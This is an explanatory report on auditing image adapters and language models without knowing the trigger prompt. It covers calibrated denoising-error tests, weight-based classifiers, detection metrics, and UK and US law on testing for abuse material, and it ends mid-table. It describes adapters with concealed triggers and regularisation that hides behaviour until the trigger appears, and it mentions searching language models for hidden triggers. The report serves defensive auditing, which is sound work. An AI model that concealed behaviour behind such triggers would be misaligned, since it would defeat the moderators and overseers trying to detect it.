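# Auditing Generative Models Without Relying on Specific Prompts

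## What it means to audit a generative model without knowing the prompt

Auditing a generative model means examining what it can produce, and the auditor is usually someone who did not build it. The auditor usually writes prompts and judges the images or text the model returns, a procedure called generative evaluation. This works when the auditor knows roughly what to ask for. An audit is prompt-free if its result does not depend on finding the particular prompt that brings out the behaviour. Some prompt-free audits examine the numbers a model computes internally, or its stored weights. Others compare a modified model with the original, or sample a model's behaviour over many ordinary inputs.

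Suppose someone uploads an adapter to Civitai, a site where hobbyists share customised image models. An adapter is a file of small changes that specialises a well-known image model when a user loads the two together. The uploader has given it a vague title, attached two landscape images and left the trigger field blank. A trigger is a word, phrase or kind of input that switches on a behaviour the model otherwise does not show. A moderator has to work out what the file enables. If the uploader trained it on photographs of a neighbour and tied her face to an invented word, the prompt "portrait of a woman" may well produce a woman who looks like nobody in particular, and the moderator will see nothing wrong.

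*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from almost exactly this position. Its moderator has the adapter and the model it modifies, but no reliable description, no trigger words, no training data and no pictures of the suspected content.

Waiting for complaints is a poor substitute for checking models at upload, because a model removed from its host may still be available elsewhere. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-made nude images on the forum 4chan, found that 63.0% of the sexual-content models available through one archive site had disappeared from their original host at least once and could still be downloaded. Prompting every upload by hand is also impractical, because adapters are quick to make and numerous. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) reports that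 training an adapter of a real person can take as few as 20 images and 15 minutes, and *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of hundreds of thousands of new adapters trained on Civitai in a single month. In the United States and several other jurisdictions, moderators cannot legally use prompting to test whether a model produces child sexual abuse material, because attempting to generate it is unlawful even if the attempt fails.

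### From noise to image

Most of the image models in question are diffusion models. In training, the developer takes an image $x_0$, adds random noise $\epsilon$ to it, and asks a neural network to work out what the noise was. The noisy image at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost all image) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as $t$ grows. The network receives $x_t$, the step number and an encoded caption $p$, and returns a guess $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, p)$. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the average of $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,p)-\epsilon\|^2$ small. This gap between predicted and actual noise is the denoising error. Anyone who holds an image and the model can compute it without generating a new picture.

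The software makes an image by running this process backwards. It starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise, removes some of it, and repeats. The early steps determine the broad structure, and the later steps determine the texture. Many models do this on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and convert it into pixels at the end.

The prompt enters through a text encoder, which turns the words into a list of vectors. Layers called cross-attention then let each part of the developing image draw on the words most relevant to it. Image software commonly strengthens the effect by running the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one ($\varnothing$), and exaggerating the difference:

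$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + \eta\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,p) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)], \qquad \eta > 1.$$

An empty prompt is therefore a routine input for such a model, and an auditor who supplies one is not feeding it something malformed.

### From text to next-word probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates a token's vector using the tokens before it. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. (Diffusion models have activations too, at every denoising step.) From the last token's final vector the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

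$$P(\text{next token} = i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

An auditor can examine a model's activations, its output probabilities or the text it generates, and the text carries the least detail. If further training has raised the probability of a revealing word from 0.1% to 2%, ten samples will usually not contain the word, but the increase is clear in the probabilities.

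### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model, the base model, on a narrower set of examples. Doing this to every weight produces a file as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheaper method behind most of the adapters discussed here. It leaves each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ as it was and learns a separate change to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

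$$\Delta W = BA, \qquad h = W_0 z + BAz,$$

where $z$ is the input to the layer and $h$ its output. If the layer takes $d_{\text{in}}$ numbers and returns $d_{\text{out}}$, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, and $B$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, while a rank-16 change to it needs only $16 \times 2{,}000 = 32{,}000$. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open image model, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, put a rank-32 adapter at about 25 megabytes, against roughly 5 gigabytes for the full model.

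The matrix $A$ measures how far the input points along each of $r$ directions, and $B$ determines what the layer adds to its output as a result. An input with no component along any of those directions gives $Az = 0$, and the layer then behaves exactly as it did in the base model. A trigger can work this way, with the change staying close to zero until a particular token pushes the input along one of those directions. But $A$ and $B$ are in the file whether or not anybody types that token. Since an adapter does nothing without its base model, the auditor will normally have that model for comparison.

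### How often the prompt is missing

Prompt uncertainty means that the auditor does not know which wording brings out a given behaviour. The clearest case is a missing prompt, where nobody has documented any wording.

Two surveys suggest that auditors can seldom learn the right prompt from uploaders' records. Yuan and colleagues collected the metadata of 100,200 adapters on Civitai and found that most listed no trigger words. Where uploaders did list one, it was sometimes a string such as "sks" or "ohwx", chosen because it means nothing to the base model. In the four categories they examined more closely (celebrities, cartoons, video games and films), a large share of the trigger words were not valid English, and many matched their own sample images poorly according to a model that scores how well text fits a picture. An auditor may therefore remain unsure which prompt to use even when a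 trigger word is listed. A missing trigger word does not prove concealment, since some adapters, such as those that impose a drawing style, can work under any prompt.

The other survey comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined the public descriptions and embedded training records of 63,288 image adapters from a large, unnamed platform. The amount of information in a record depended largely on which training program the uploader had used. One program, used for 21% of the adapters, wrote a detailed header covering the settings, the image dataset and how often captions and trigger words occurred. Another, used for 45%, stored only the base model, the number of training steps and a single trigger token. The rest were a mixture.

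Yuan and colleagues found that most uploaders had not listed trigger words. But the program behind 45% of the institute's sample writes a trigger token into the file, so a moderator who opens the file may find a word that the public page omits. The institute's figures show that the record is usually thin and that the uploader can edit or delete it. When the record survives, it can be very informative. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reproduces adapter files that still list the training captions, with a count beside each.

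Deliberate hiding looks rare in the available records. Of the 13,224 adapters with detailed headers, 12.4% used a rare trigger word. Only 22 of those also used regularisation, which here means training on ordinary images as well so that the model looks normal until the trigger appears. This is weak evidence, because an uploader with something to hide has good reason to strip the header.

### What "without specific prompts" can mean

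The phrase covers procedures that need quite different things from the auditor.

Some audits use no text at all. Africa and colleagues never run the model. They extract from each weight change the main direction in which it pushes the layer's output, and a simple classifier sorts adapters by those directions. The result therefore doesn't depend on how a prompt is worded. The method assumes that the auditor has adapters with known contents, made for the same base model, to train the classifier on, and that whatever separates those adapters will also separate the next upload.

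Other audits must give the model some text to run it, so they use a placeholder prompt, which is an empty, random or machine-written caption whose wording is not supposed to matter. Yuan and colleagues tried all three kinds in an audit that compares the denoising errors of the fine-tuned model and its base on pictures of a named concept. Machine-written captions did almost as well as the true training prompts, and empty or random ones only slightly worse. Whether wording matters still needs testing for other audits, since they tested only their own method on one base model. Their audit also needs reference examples, which are images of the concept that the auditor already holds. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that this requirement rules the method out for abuse material. Their alternative, Gaussian probing, records a model's activations as it processes random noise. They call it prompt-free,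 and Africa and colleagues left the text input empty when they reran it. In the terms used here, that makes it a placeholder audit that needs no reference examples.

The remaining approach is to average over many generic prompts or passages of text that don't target the suspected behaviour. An auditor who reads outputs assumes that the behaviour appears at some rate $q$ under ordinary inputs. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent samples is then $1-(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is one in a thousand, 1,000 samples will miss the behaviour 37% of the time and 3,000 samples will miss it about 5% of the time. If the behaviour requires a trigger that never occurs in the prompts, $q = 0$ and more sampling does not help. An auditor who averages activations or probabilities instead doesn't need to see the behaviour, but has to assume that fine-tuning detectably changed those values even on unrelated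 text.

Qiu and colleagues instead try to recover the missing prompt. They score candidate prompts by how strongly each aligns with the adapter's weights, which requires no images, and generate images only for a shortlist. Their result depends on finding a good prompt, but the auditor does not need to know one beforehand.

### Trained on, can produce, tends to produce

Audits also differ in what they claim about the model, and published work does not always keep the claims apart.

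The narrowest claim an audit can make is that someone trained the model on a certain kind of material. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether an adapter's maker fine-tuned it directly on data from a harmful category. They exclude harmful abilities that arise when a user merges models or loads several adapters at once. Even a correct answer about training can need interpretation, because fine-tuning changes more than its target. Qiu and colleagues distinguish the concept an adapter's creator meant to teach from "collateral" concepts that also changed during training. Simply comparing the adapted model with the base model may pick up either.

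A claim about ability goes further. Yuan and colleagues count a concept as present if the model can generate recognisable images matching a few reference examples. A failed test is weak evidence that a concept is absent in this sense. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, having a capability, from performance, successfully showing it. A moderator who types the wrong words observes poor performance and learns little about competence. A model's abilities can also differ from what it was trained on. A base model may already be able to draw something that no adapter taught it, and an adapter trained for too few steps may never produce its subject. In their controlled tests, Yuan and colleagues used the concept each model had been fine-tuned on as the correct answer, so strictly they measured how accurately their method identifies what a model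 was trained on. Concluding that the model can generate that concept requires a further inference, which is reasonable for a properly trained adapter.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's propensity, which is what it tends to do, from its capability, which is what it can do. The adapter with the neighbour's face can produce her likeness but hardly ever does under ordinary prompts. A propensity is a rate, so it has a value only relative to a population of prompts, which someone has to choose. Suriyakumar and colleagues make the same point about moderation when they write that how harmful an adapter is depends on how people are likely to use it. They add that a platform might accept a moderate leaning towards adult content but tolerate none towards content involving minors.

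Methods for measuring a model's tendencies, or propensities, are less developed than those for measuring its capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that AI evaluation has concentrated on capabilities, and that most indicators of propensity only count instances of a bias. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already expects developers to consider propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as a source of risk in addition to capabilities.

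### Counting a detector's mistakes

Many prompt-free audits compare a score with a cut-off to decide whether to flag the model or let it pass. The counts below fit the percentages that Yuan and colleagues published for 174 celebrity adapters from Civitai, assuming each adapter was tested once with images of its own celebrity and once with unrelated images.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present (174 tests) | 162 | 12 |
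| Concept absent (174 tests) | 9 | 165 |

The detector catches 162 of the 174 real cases, a recall of 93.1%. Of its 171 flags, 162 are right, a precision of 94.7%. It wrongly flags 9 of the 174 harmless cases, a false positive rate of 5.2%.

Precision depends on how common the real cases are, and half the tests here were positive by design. If only 100 of 10,000 uploads contained the concept, a detector with the same recall and false positive rate would catch 93 of them and wrongly flag about 512 of the other 9,900, so only around 15% of its flags would be right.

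These figures all describe a detector at a single cut-off, while AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises it over every cut-off. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For example, if two positives score 0.9 and 0.6 and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

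A classifier can have a high AUROC and still make many wrong decisions. Africa and colleagues used a classifier to sort adapters into seven subject categories. Its AUROC, averaged over the categories, was 0.976, but when it had to choose a single category for each adapter, its balanced accuracy (the average of the per-category hit rates) was 0.761. AUROC also doesn't measure how many harmless uploads a platform will block, which depends on the false positive rate at the cut-off the platform uses.

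## Choosing a method: the question, the access and the law

An auditor who lacks the prompt still has to decide what to ask about the model. A moderator with a vaguely titled adapter might want to know whether it generates images of one particular woman, whether it belongs with the pornographic adapters the site bans, or what it contains. Each question calls for a different method. The files and examples the auditor has, and what the law permits anyone to do with them, also limit the choice.

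### The question and the materials

A question about a named concept is the narrowest kind, and it can get the most definite answer. The auditor knows what to look for and usually has a few pictures of it.

To check whether an adapter produces a category of content, such as adult content, an auditor needs example adapters with known contents rather than example pictures. A classifier trained on those adapters can only assign the categories it learned, so an adapter made for something else will get the wrong label or a low score in every category.

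An auditor needs no examples to test whether anything at all is hidden in a model, but the result is less precise. It is often a clue, such as an odd cluster of words, that a person then has to investigate.

| Question | Method | What the auditor needs | What it returns | Does it generate output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an image model contain a named concept? | Denoising-error comparison | The model, its base model, a few images of the concept | Present or absent | No |
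| Is a removed concept really gone? | Tests of concept removal | The edited model's weights, usually images of the concept | Signs that the concept survives, or none | Usually |
| Does an adapter belong to a harmful category? | Gaussian probing | The adapter, its base model, labelled adapters for the same base | A score for the category | No |
| Which category does an adapter belong to? | Weight classification | The adapter file, labelled adapters for the same base | A category | No |
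| What did an adapter's maker want it to draw? | Scoring prompts against weights | The adapter, its base model, a list of candidate prompts | A shortlist of concepts | For the shortlist |
| What did fine-tuning change in a language model? | Comparison on unrelated text | Both models, with activations or output probabilities | Clues to the training topic | Optional |
| Does a language model hide anything? | Trigger and behaviour search | Usually weights or activations | Candidate triggers or behaviours | Often |
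| How often does a behaviour occur? | Output sampling | Outputs only | A rate over the chosen prompts | Yes |

Before trying any of these methods, a platform can check whether an uploaded file matches a known abusive model. *Position*, a paper on AI and child safety (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), describes lists of hashes (short digital fingerprints) of such models, which hosts use to block repeat uploads. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy, so even a trivial edit to the file prevents a match.

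### Who gets to see inside the model

Only output sampling works through an ordinary chat window or image website. The other methods need at least some of the model's internal numbers, and how much an auditor can see affects what the audit can establish.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) defines levels of access by what an attacker could do. A user with black-box access can only choose the prompt, while a user with white-box access has the weights and can also choose the starting noise or retrain the model. Nobody can rule out a harmful output by testing, because that would mean trying every combination of prompt and noise.

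Their experiments illustrate why the level matters. They removed most pictures of children from a training set, trained image models on the rest, and measured how many prompts it took to get a picture of a child wearing glasses. Filtering made this harder, but at most 12 prompts were enough to succeed with high probability. When they fine-tuned the filtered models on 1,000 images of children, the number of prompts fell to roughly what an unfiltered model needed. An auditor who could only prompt the filtered models would not have seen that anyone with the weights could remove the filter's protection by fine-tuning.

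*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors with access to weights, activations and gradients can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it to see what emerges. It also calls for access to training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results, and proposes technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. Most of the methods in the table came later, and they strengthen the argument because several of them cannot run without the weights.

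Access is hardly in dispute for adapters on a public site, since the host already has the file and the base model is usually open. For closed models, an outside auditor mostly depends on the developer's permission. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that companies' policies bar researchers from jailbreaking systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, even to assess national security threats. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise to protect testing done in good faith. People who look for flaws in conventional software already have similar protections.

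Public authorities have legal powers that private auditors, charities and universities lack. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. The Commission can also request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

The United States had no federal AI law in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate a developer and its most advanced models. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. These risks involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, so the bill would do little for someone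 screening image adapters. Senators were separately discussing whether to let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to a Reuters story republished as Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Such tests might not include access to a model's weights.

Outsiders also can't count on developers' documents. Kale and colleagues checked the public documentation of 14 popular image and video generators. The cards for Sora and Sora 2 reported evaluations for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but those for Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, FLUX.1 and SDXL did not. Midjourney and Grok Imagine had no card. The researchers caution that a developer may have safeguards it hasn't documented.

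### When the test is itself a crime

For most harmful content, generative evaluation is slow or unpleasant but lawful. For CSAM it is generally illegal. Kale and colleagues set out what US law, broadly, allows four groups to do:

- The general public may not possess CSAM, train on it or generate it.
- AI developers and hosts mostly may not either, though they can use hashes of known images and in limited cases may train detectors on numerical summaries of material found on their own platforms.
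- Reporting hotlines, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, may hold the material and train detectors on it, but may not generate it, so they cannot test a model by prompting.
- Law enforcement may do all of these things, but may lack the money or the technical staff.

Creţu and colleagues note that countries' laws differ on drawings and other fictional depictions, which leaves the legal status of some AI-generated material in dispute. A tester can't rely on that uncertainty, because nobody knows what a prompt will produce until the model has run.

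The restrictions also affect methods that generate nothing. Gaussian probing and weight classification need no reference images, but someone must still supply adapters known to have been made for abuse. Suriyakumar and colleagues obtained theirs through authorised bodies. Kale and colleagues warn that researchers who search for such models themselves may face legal risks. An authorised body could train the classifier and platforms could run it, since a platform would then need only the uploaded adapter and its base model.

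Kale and colleagues argue from this that child safety needs new technical methods. They consider the objection that existing methods, such as data filtering and adversarial testing, would be enough if applied more consistently. They reply that these methods assume access to data and outputs that the law prohibits. This reply is convincing for generative evaluation but less so for data filtering, because companies already filter data with hashes and classifiers, though imperfectly.

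### The British testing defence

The United Kingdom has gone furthest towards giving testers a lawful route. In November 2025 ministers proposed powers to designate AI developers and charities as authorised testers. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gave the Internet Watch Foundation as an example. The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

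Section 111 of the Act, in force since 29 June 2026, allows the Secretary of State to create defences by regulation for authorised testers who investigate whether someone may have made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or who test whether anyone could use it for that purpose. This is close to the distinction between what a model was trained for and what it can produce. The regulations may set conditions, make it an offence to breach them, and provide for fees. In the House of Lords, the minister promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" and said that Parliament would have to approve any regulations (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

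The section only creates a power to make regulations, so a tester has no defence under it until regulations exist and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester. Its scope could still be wide. The listed offences include creating a purported intimate image of an adult, so an authorisation could also cover tests of an adapter like the one with the neighbour's face.

Section 72 of the same Act makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted for creating CSA images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. Once it is, someone doing a prompt-free audit could commit it just by keeping the adapter on a disk, without ever running it. According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing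 Act 2026* (2026), the testing defence is meant to let suitable organisations possess these models too. Another defence covers acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but the accused would have to prove it.

An internet service that stores a user's upload does not commit the offence if it did not know what the file was and promptly removes it, or disables access, on finding out. It is unclear whether a detector's score amounts to knowledge. Where real cases are rare, most flags may be false, so a court could reasonably treat a flag as a reason to investigate further, though the service cannot do that by generating an image.

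### The missing American counterpart

The United States had no comparable federal defence when Mithani surveyed the options in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), and in July 2026 Kale and colleagues were still asking policymakers to create a route for vetted institutions. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but this does not protect testers from federal prosecution.

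Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford whom Mithani interviewed, favours a narrow safe harbour passed by Congress. The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a letter promising not to prosecute, much as it did for good-faith security research in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw it. Companies could also negotiate their own agreements, but these would be hard to extend to everyone who needs one. The main worry about any safe harbour is that offenders would pose as testers, so Pfefferkorn would protect only people a particular company employs or has under contract. That would suit large developers but could leave out independent auditors.

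Developers are asking for something similar. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls on US states to clarify liability for attempts and to allow a good-faith safe harbour for preventing CSAM. Congress has paid more attention to offenders and to buyers of AI models. The ENFORCE Act concerns penalties for people who create or distribute CSAM. It passed the Senate in December 2025, according to *Cornyn, Blumenthal, Lee, Kennedy Bill to Prosecute AI-Generated CSAM Passes Senate Unanimously* (2025), from Senator Cornyn's office. Senator Mark Warner's bill would bar federal agencies from using models that generate CSAM and require the standards agency NIST to produce benchmarks and tests, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

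### Testing a stand-in

Some developers avoid the subject entirely, and others test a lawful stand-in. The child protection charity Thorn suggests treating a model as capable of producing abuse images if it can draw both children and nude adults, because image models often combine concepts they learned separately. Creţu and colleagues used a similar proxy in their experiments, "child wearing glasses", in which the glasses represented sexual content.

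Kale and colleagues trained image models on 4,000 pictures of blonde people without glasses, plus a varying number of pictures of people with glasses who were not blonde. With 750 pictures of glasses, about 0.1% of the outputs showed a blonde person wearing them. With 1,000, the share was 1.5%. They then switched to black hair and steered each image towards one attribute in the early denoising steps and the other in the later ones. With only 250 pictures of glasses, this produced the combination more than 25% of the time. They describe the first measurement as propensity and the second as capability. An auditor who only sampled the model in the ordinary way would have badly underestimated what a determined user could get from it.

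A proxy is most useful for a base model, where the concern is whether the model can combine two ordinary concepts. It is much less informative about an uploaded adapter. An adapter trained on abuse images and one trained on family photographs might both draw a child wearing glasses well. To tell them apart without generating anything illegal, the auditor has to examine the adapter itself.

### Reviewers and volume

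Even where generation is lawful, somebody has to look at the results. Kale and colleagues cite evidence of trauma among content moderators, police and data labellers who see abuse material, and expect similar risks for people who test models. Blurring images and automating the prompts can reduce exposure, but people are still needed because automated tools may miss strange prompts that image models respond to. Suriyakumar and colleagues add that hate speech, intimate images and weapons-related content can also be a burden to evaluate, and that reviewers with the right expertise may be scarce.

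The workload is also very large. If a site receives 100,000 adapters a month and a reviewer spends two seconds on each of 100 test images per adapter, the review takes about 5,600 hours a month, or 35 people working full time at 160 hours each.

A prompt-free screen can narrow the uploads that need review to those it flags. For most categories of content, a moderator can then check a flagged model by generating a few images. For suspected CSAM in the United States, neither the platform nor the hotline may do this, so a platform that wants confirmation from the model's output has to involve the police.

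## Testing an image model for a named concept when the prompt is unknown

Suppose the neighbour whose face the adapter was trained on finds out and sends the moderator ten photographs of herself. The moderator still doesn't know the invented word that brings up her face, but can now test whether the adapter has learned to draw her. Yuan and colleagues designed their comparison of denoising errors, Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing (PAIA), for this situation. If the adapter lowers the error much more for her photographs than for pictures of other people, it has probably learned her face.

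### How the audit works

Fine-tuning on pictures of someone lowers the denoising error on those pictures, and normally on other pictures of the same person too. The error alone is a poor guide, because a plain studio portrait is easier to denoise than a crowded street whatever the model has learned. Yuan and colleagues therefore subtract the base model's error on the same noisy picture and call the result the calibrated error:

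$$\mathcal{L}^t_{\text{ce}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,t,p)-\epsilon\|^2 - \|\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,t,p)-\epsilon\|^2\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the base model's weights, $\theta'$ for the same weights with the adapter loaded, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the pictures. A negative value means the adapter helps.

With the true training prompts, this measure separated learned from unlearned concepts best in the early, noisy steps (large $t$), when the model settles the broad structure of a picture. Those are also the steps at which the prompt has the most influence, so a wrong prompt does the most damage where the measurement is most informative. To get round this, the researchers undo part of the fine-tuning for the early steps. They call the result the conditional calibrated error:

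$$\mathcal{L}^t_{\text{cce}} = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,t,p)-\epsilon\|^2 - \|\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,t,p)-\epsilon\|^2\right], & t \le T/2,\\[4pt] \mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon_{\theta''}(x_t,t,p)-\epsilon\|^2 - \|\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,t,p)-\epsilon\|^2\right], & t > T/2, \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps. The weights $\theta''$ include all the adapter's changes except those to the cross-attention layers, which go back to their values in the base model.

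The prompt enters the image network through cross-attention, so restoring the original cross-attention layers keeps the adapter from changing how they respond to a misleading prompt. The prompt still affects both models, but much of its effect should cancel in the subtraction. Restoring these layers also removes whatever the adapter learned in them. If an adapter changed only cross-attention, $\theta''$ would equal $\theta$, the early error would be exactly zero, and the audit would have to rely on the late steps alone.

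The full procedure has four steps:

1. Collect about 100 irrelevant images, meaning pictures of things the adapter is not expected to draw. For a celebrity, Yuan and colleagues used pictures of other celebrities.
2. Give each image a placeholder prompt, add noise at several values of $t$, and compute the conditional calibrated error at each one. Every image then has a short list of numbers.
3. Fit an Isolation Forest to these lists. This is a standard outlier detector that splits the data at random until each point is alone. A point far from the others needs few splits.
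4. Compute the same numbers for the reference images. If the detector marks them as outliers, conclude that the adapter has learned the concept.

The detector needs no positive examples for its training, which matters because an uploader may supply fewer than ten sample images.

The next table works through the calculation for only two steps, using invented numbers and $T = 1{,}000$, so the switch comes at step 500. The last column divides the difference by the base model's error, as Yuan and colleagues do when they compare steps.

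| Picture | Step | Base model's error | Adapted model's error | Difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 800 (cross-attention restored) | 0.050 | 0.046 | −0.004 | −8% |
| Neighbour | 200 (all changes active) | 0.300 | 0.288 | −0.012 | −4% |
| Stranger | 800 (cross-attention restored) | 0.050 | 0.051 | +0.001 | +2% |
| Stranger | 200 (all changes active) | 0.300 | 0.303 | +0.003 | +1% |

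The neighbour's picture becomes the point (−8%, −4%) and the stranger's becomes (+2%, +1%). If all 100 irrelevant pictures lie between −1% and +4% at both steps, a few random splits will isolate the neighbour's point, so the audit flags it.

An Isolation Forest doesn't account for direction, however. A picture at (+12%, +9%), on which the adapter made denoising much worse, would be just as isolated, and the published procedure doesn't check the sign. An auditor could easily add that check. Choosing irrelevant images that resemble the references in everything except the concept also helps, since cartoons might stand out from photographs merely because they are cartoons. Yuan and colleagues suggest using rare images in practice because an adapter is unlikely to have learned them. Such images are easier to find, but they don't resemble the references as closely.

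### Why the prompt matters less late in denoising

The audit leaves the adapter's cross-attention active in the second half of denoising and assumes that the prompt has little effect at that stage. Yuan and colleagues support this assumption with a theorem and a measurement, but nearly all of the support comes from the measurement.

For each part of the image, a cross-attention layer assigns every token in the prompt a weight $S_j$. The weights add up to 1. The layer then returns $Y = \sum_j S_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is the token's encoded vector multiplied by a matrix $W_V$. A change to the prompt can alter both the weights and the vectors $v_j$, so the bound on the layer's sensitivity has two terms:

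$$\left\|\frac{\partial Y}{\partial p}\right\| \le C_1\,\|\operatorname{diag}(S)-SS^{\top}\|\,\|p\| + C_2.$$

The first term covers the change in the weights, and the second, $C_2 = \|W_V\|$, covers the change in the vectors. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1 and the text encoder normalises its output, so the right-hand side is bounded. The theorem states that the layer is therefore Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in the encoded prompt can't produce an arbitrarily large change in the output. This holds at every step, but it doesn't imply that the sensitivity falls as denoising goes on, which the paper concludes straight after the proof.

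The evidence for a fall comes from the attention weights. CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5, puts a start token before every prompt. Yuan and colleagues tracked the weight on this token, averaged over their celebrity and cartoon models, and found that it approached 1 in the late steps while $\|\operatorname{diag}(S)-SS^{\top}\|$ fell towards 0. The second finding largely follows from the first, because for a single token the quantity is $S(1-S)$, which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 and about 0.05 at 0.95.

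Even then, only the first term of the bound has shrunk. If all the attention went to the word "red", the weights would be perfectly stable, but replacing "red" with "blue" would replace $v_j$ and change the output completely. Concentrated attention makes the layer insensitive to the prompt only if it falls on the same token for every prompt.

CLIP's text encoder is causal, like the language models described earlier: it updates each token using only that token and the ones before it. Nothing comes before the start token, so its final vector is identical for "a photo of a dog", for "ohwx woman" and for an empty prompt. The start token in this encoder therefore carries no information about the prompt, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as the token that typically carries the most meaning. This explains their result better than their own account does, because as attention moves onto the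 start token, the layer's output approaches a constant vector whatever the auditor typed.

The size of the remaining effect is easy to bound. Suppose at least $1-\delta$ of the attention lies on the start token under two different prompts, and let $D$ be the largest distance between the start token's vector $v_{\text{start}}$ and any other token's. Since

$$Y = v_{\text{start}} + \sum_{j \ne \text{start}} S_j\,(v_j - v_{\text{start}}),$$

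each output lies within $\delta D$ of $v_{\text{start}}$, so for the same image features the two outputs differ by at most $2\delta D$. With 95% of the attention on the start token, that is a tenth of $D$. This holds for one layer, and small differences could still build up over many.

The audit has another advantage over ordinary generation because its noisy picture comes from a photograph, so no prompt has shaped it. In ordinary generation, the prompt shapes the early steps, and its effects remain in the picture even if the later steps don't use the prompt.

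If this explanation is right, the result depends on the text encoder. FLUX.1 takes its prompt tokens from T5, an encoder that reads text in both directions and has no constant first token. Yuan and colleagues tested only adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so anyone using the audit on a newer model would need to measure prompt sensitivity again.

### Adapters with known contents

For their controlled tests, Yuan and colleagues collected about 20 photographs of each of 50 celebrities and an average of 417 pictures of each of 10 cartoon characters, such as Pikachu and Bart Simpson. They trained rank-64 adapters on half the pictures, with captions written by the captioning model BLIP, and kept the other half for the audit, so a correct detection meant recognising a person from photographs the adapter had never seen. Some adapters contained one concept and others two or three. The paper gives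 a total of 320 models, although the groups it describes add up to 240.

The researchers compared PAIA with six versions of generative evaluation, pairing each of three prompt sources with each of two judges. The simplest source was a caption of the reference image. The other two, UnlearnDiff and PEZ, search for a prompt automatically. UnlearnDiff looks for wording that makes a model produce a concept that was supposed to be removed from it, and PEZ uses gradients to adjust a prompt's words. One judge was an image classifier trained on the same celebrities or characters. The other was CLIP, which scored how closely the generated image matched each name. The times below are for checking one celebrity with ten images.

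| Method | Celebrities: accuracy | Celebrities: recall | Cartoons: accuracy | Cartoons: recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption + classifier | 53% | 6% | 79% | 66% | 75 |
| Caption + CLIP | 57% | 32% | 63% | 68% | 76 |
| UnlearnDiff + classifier | 58% | 92% | 60% | 100% | 2,010 |
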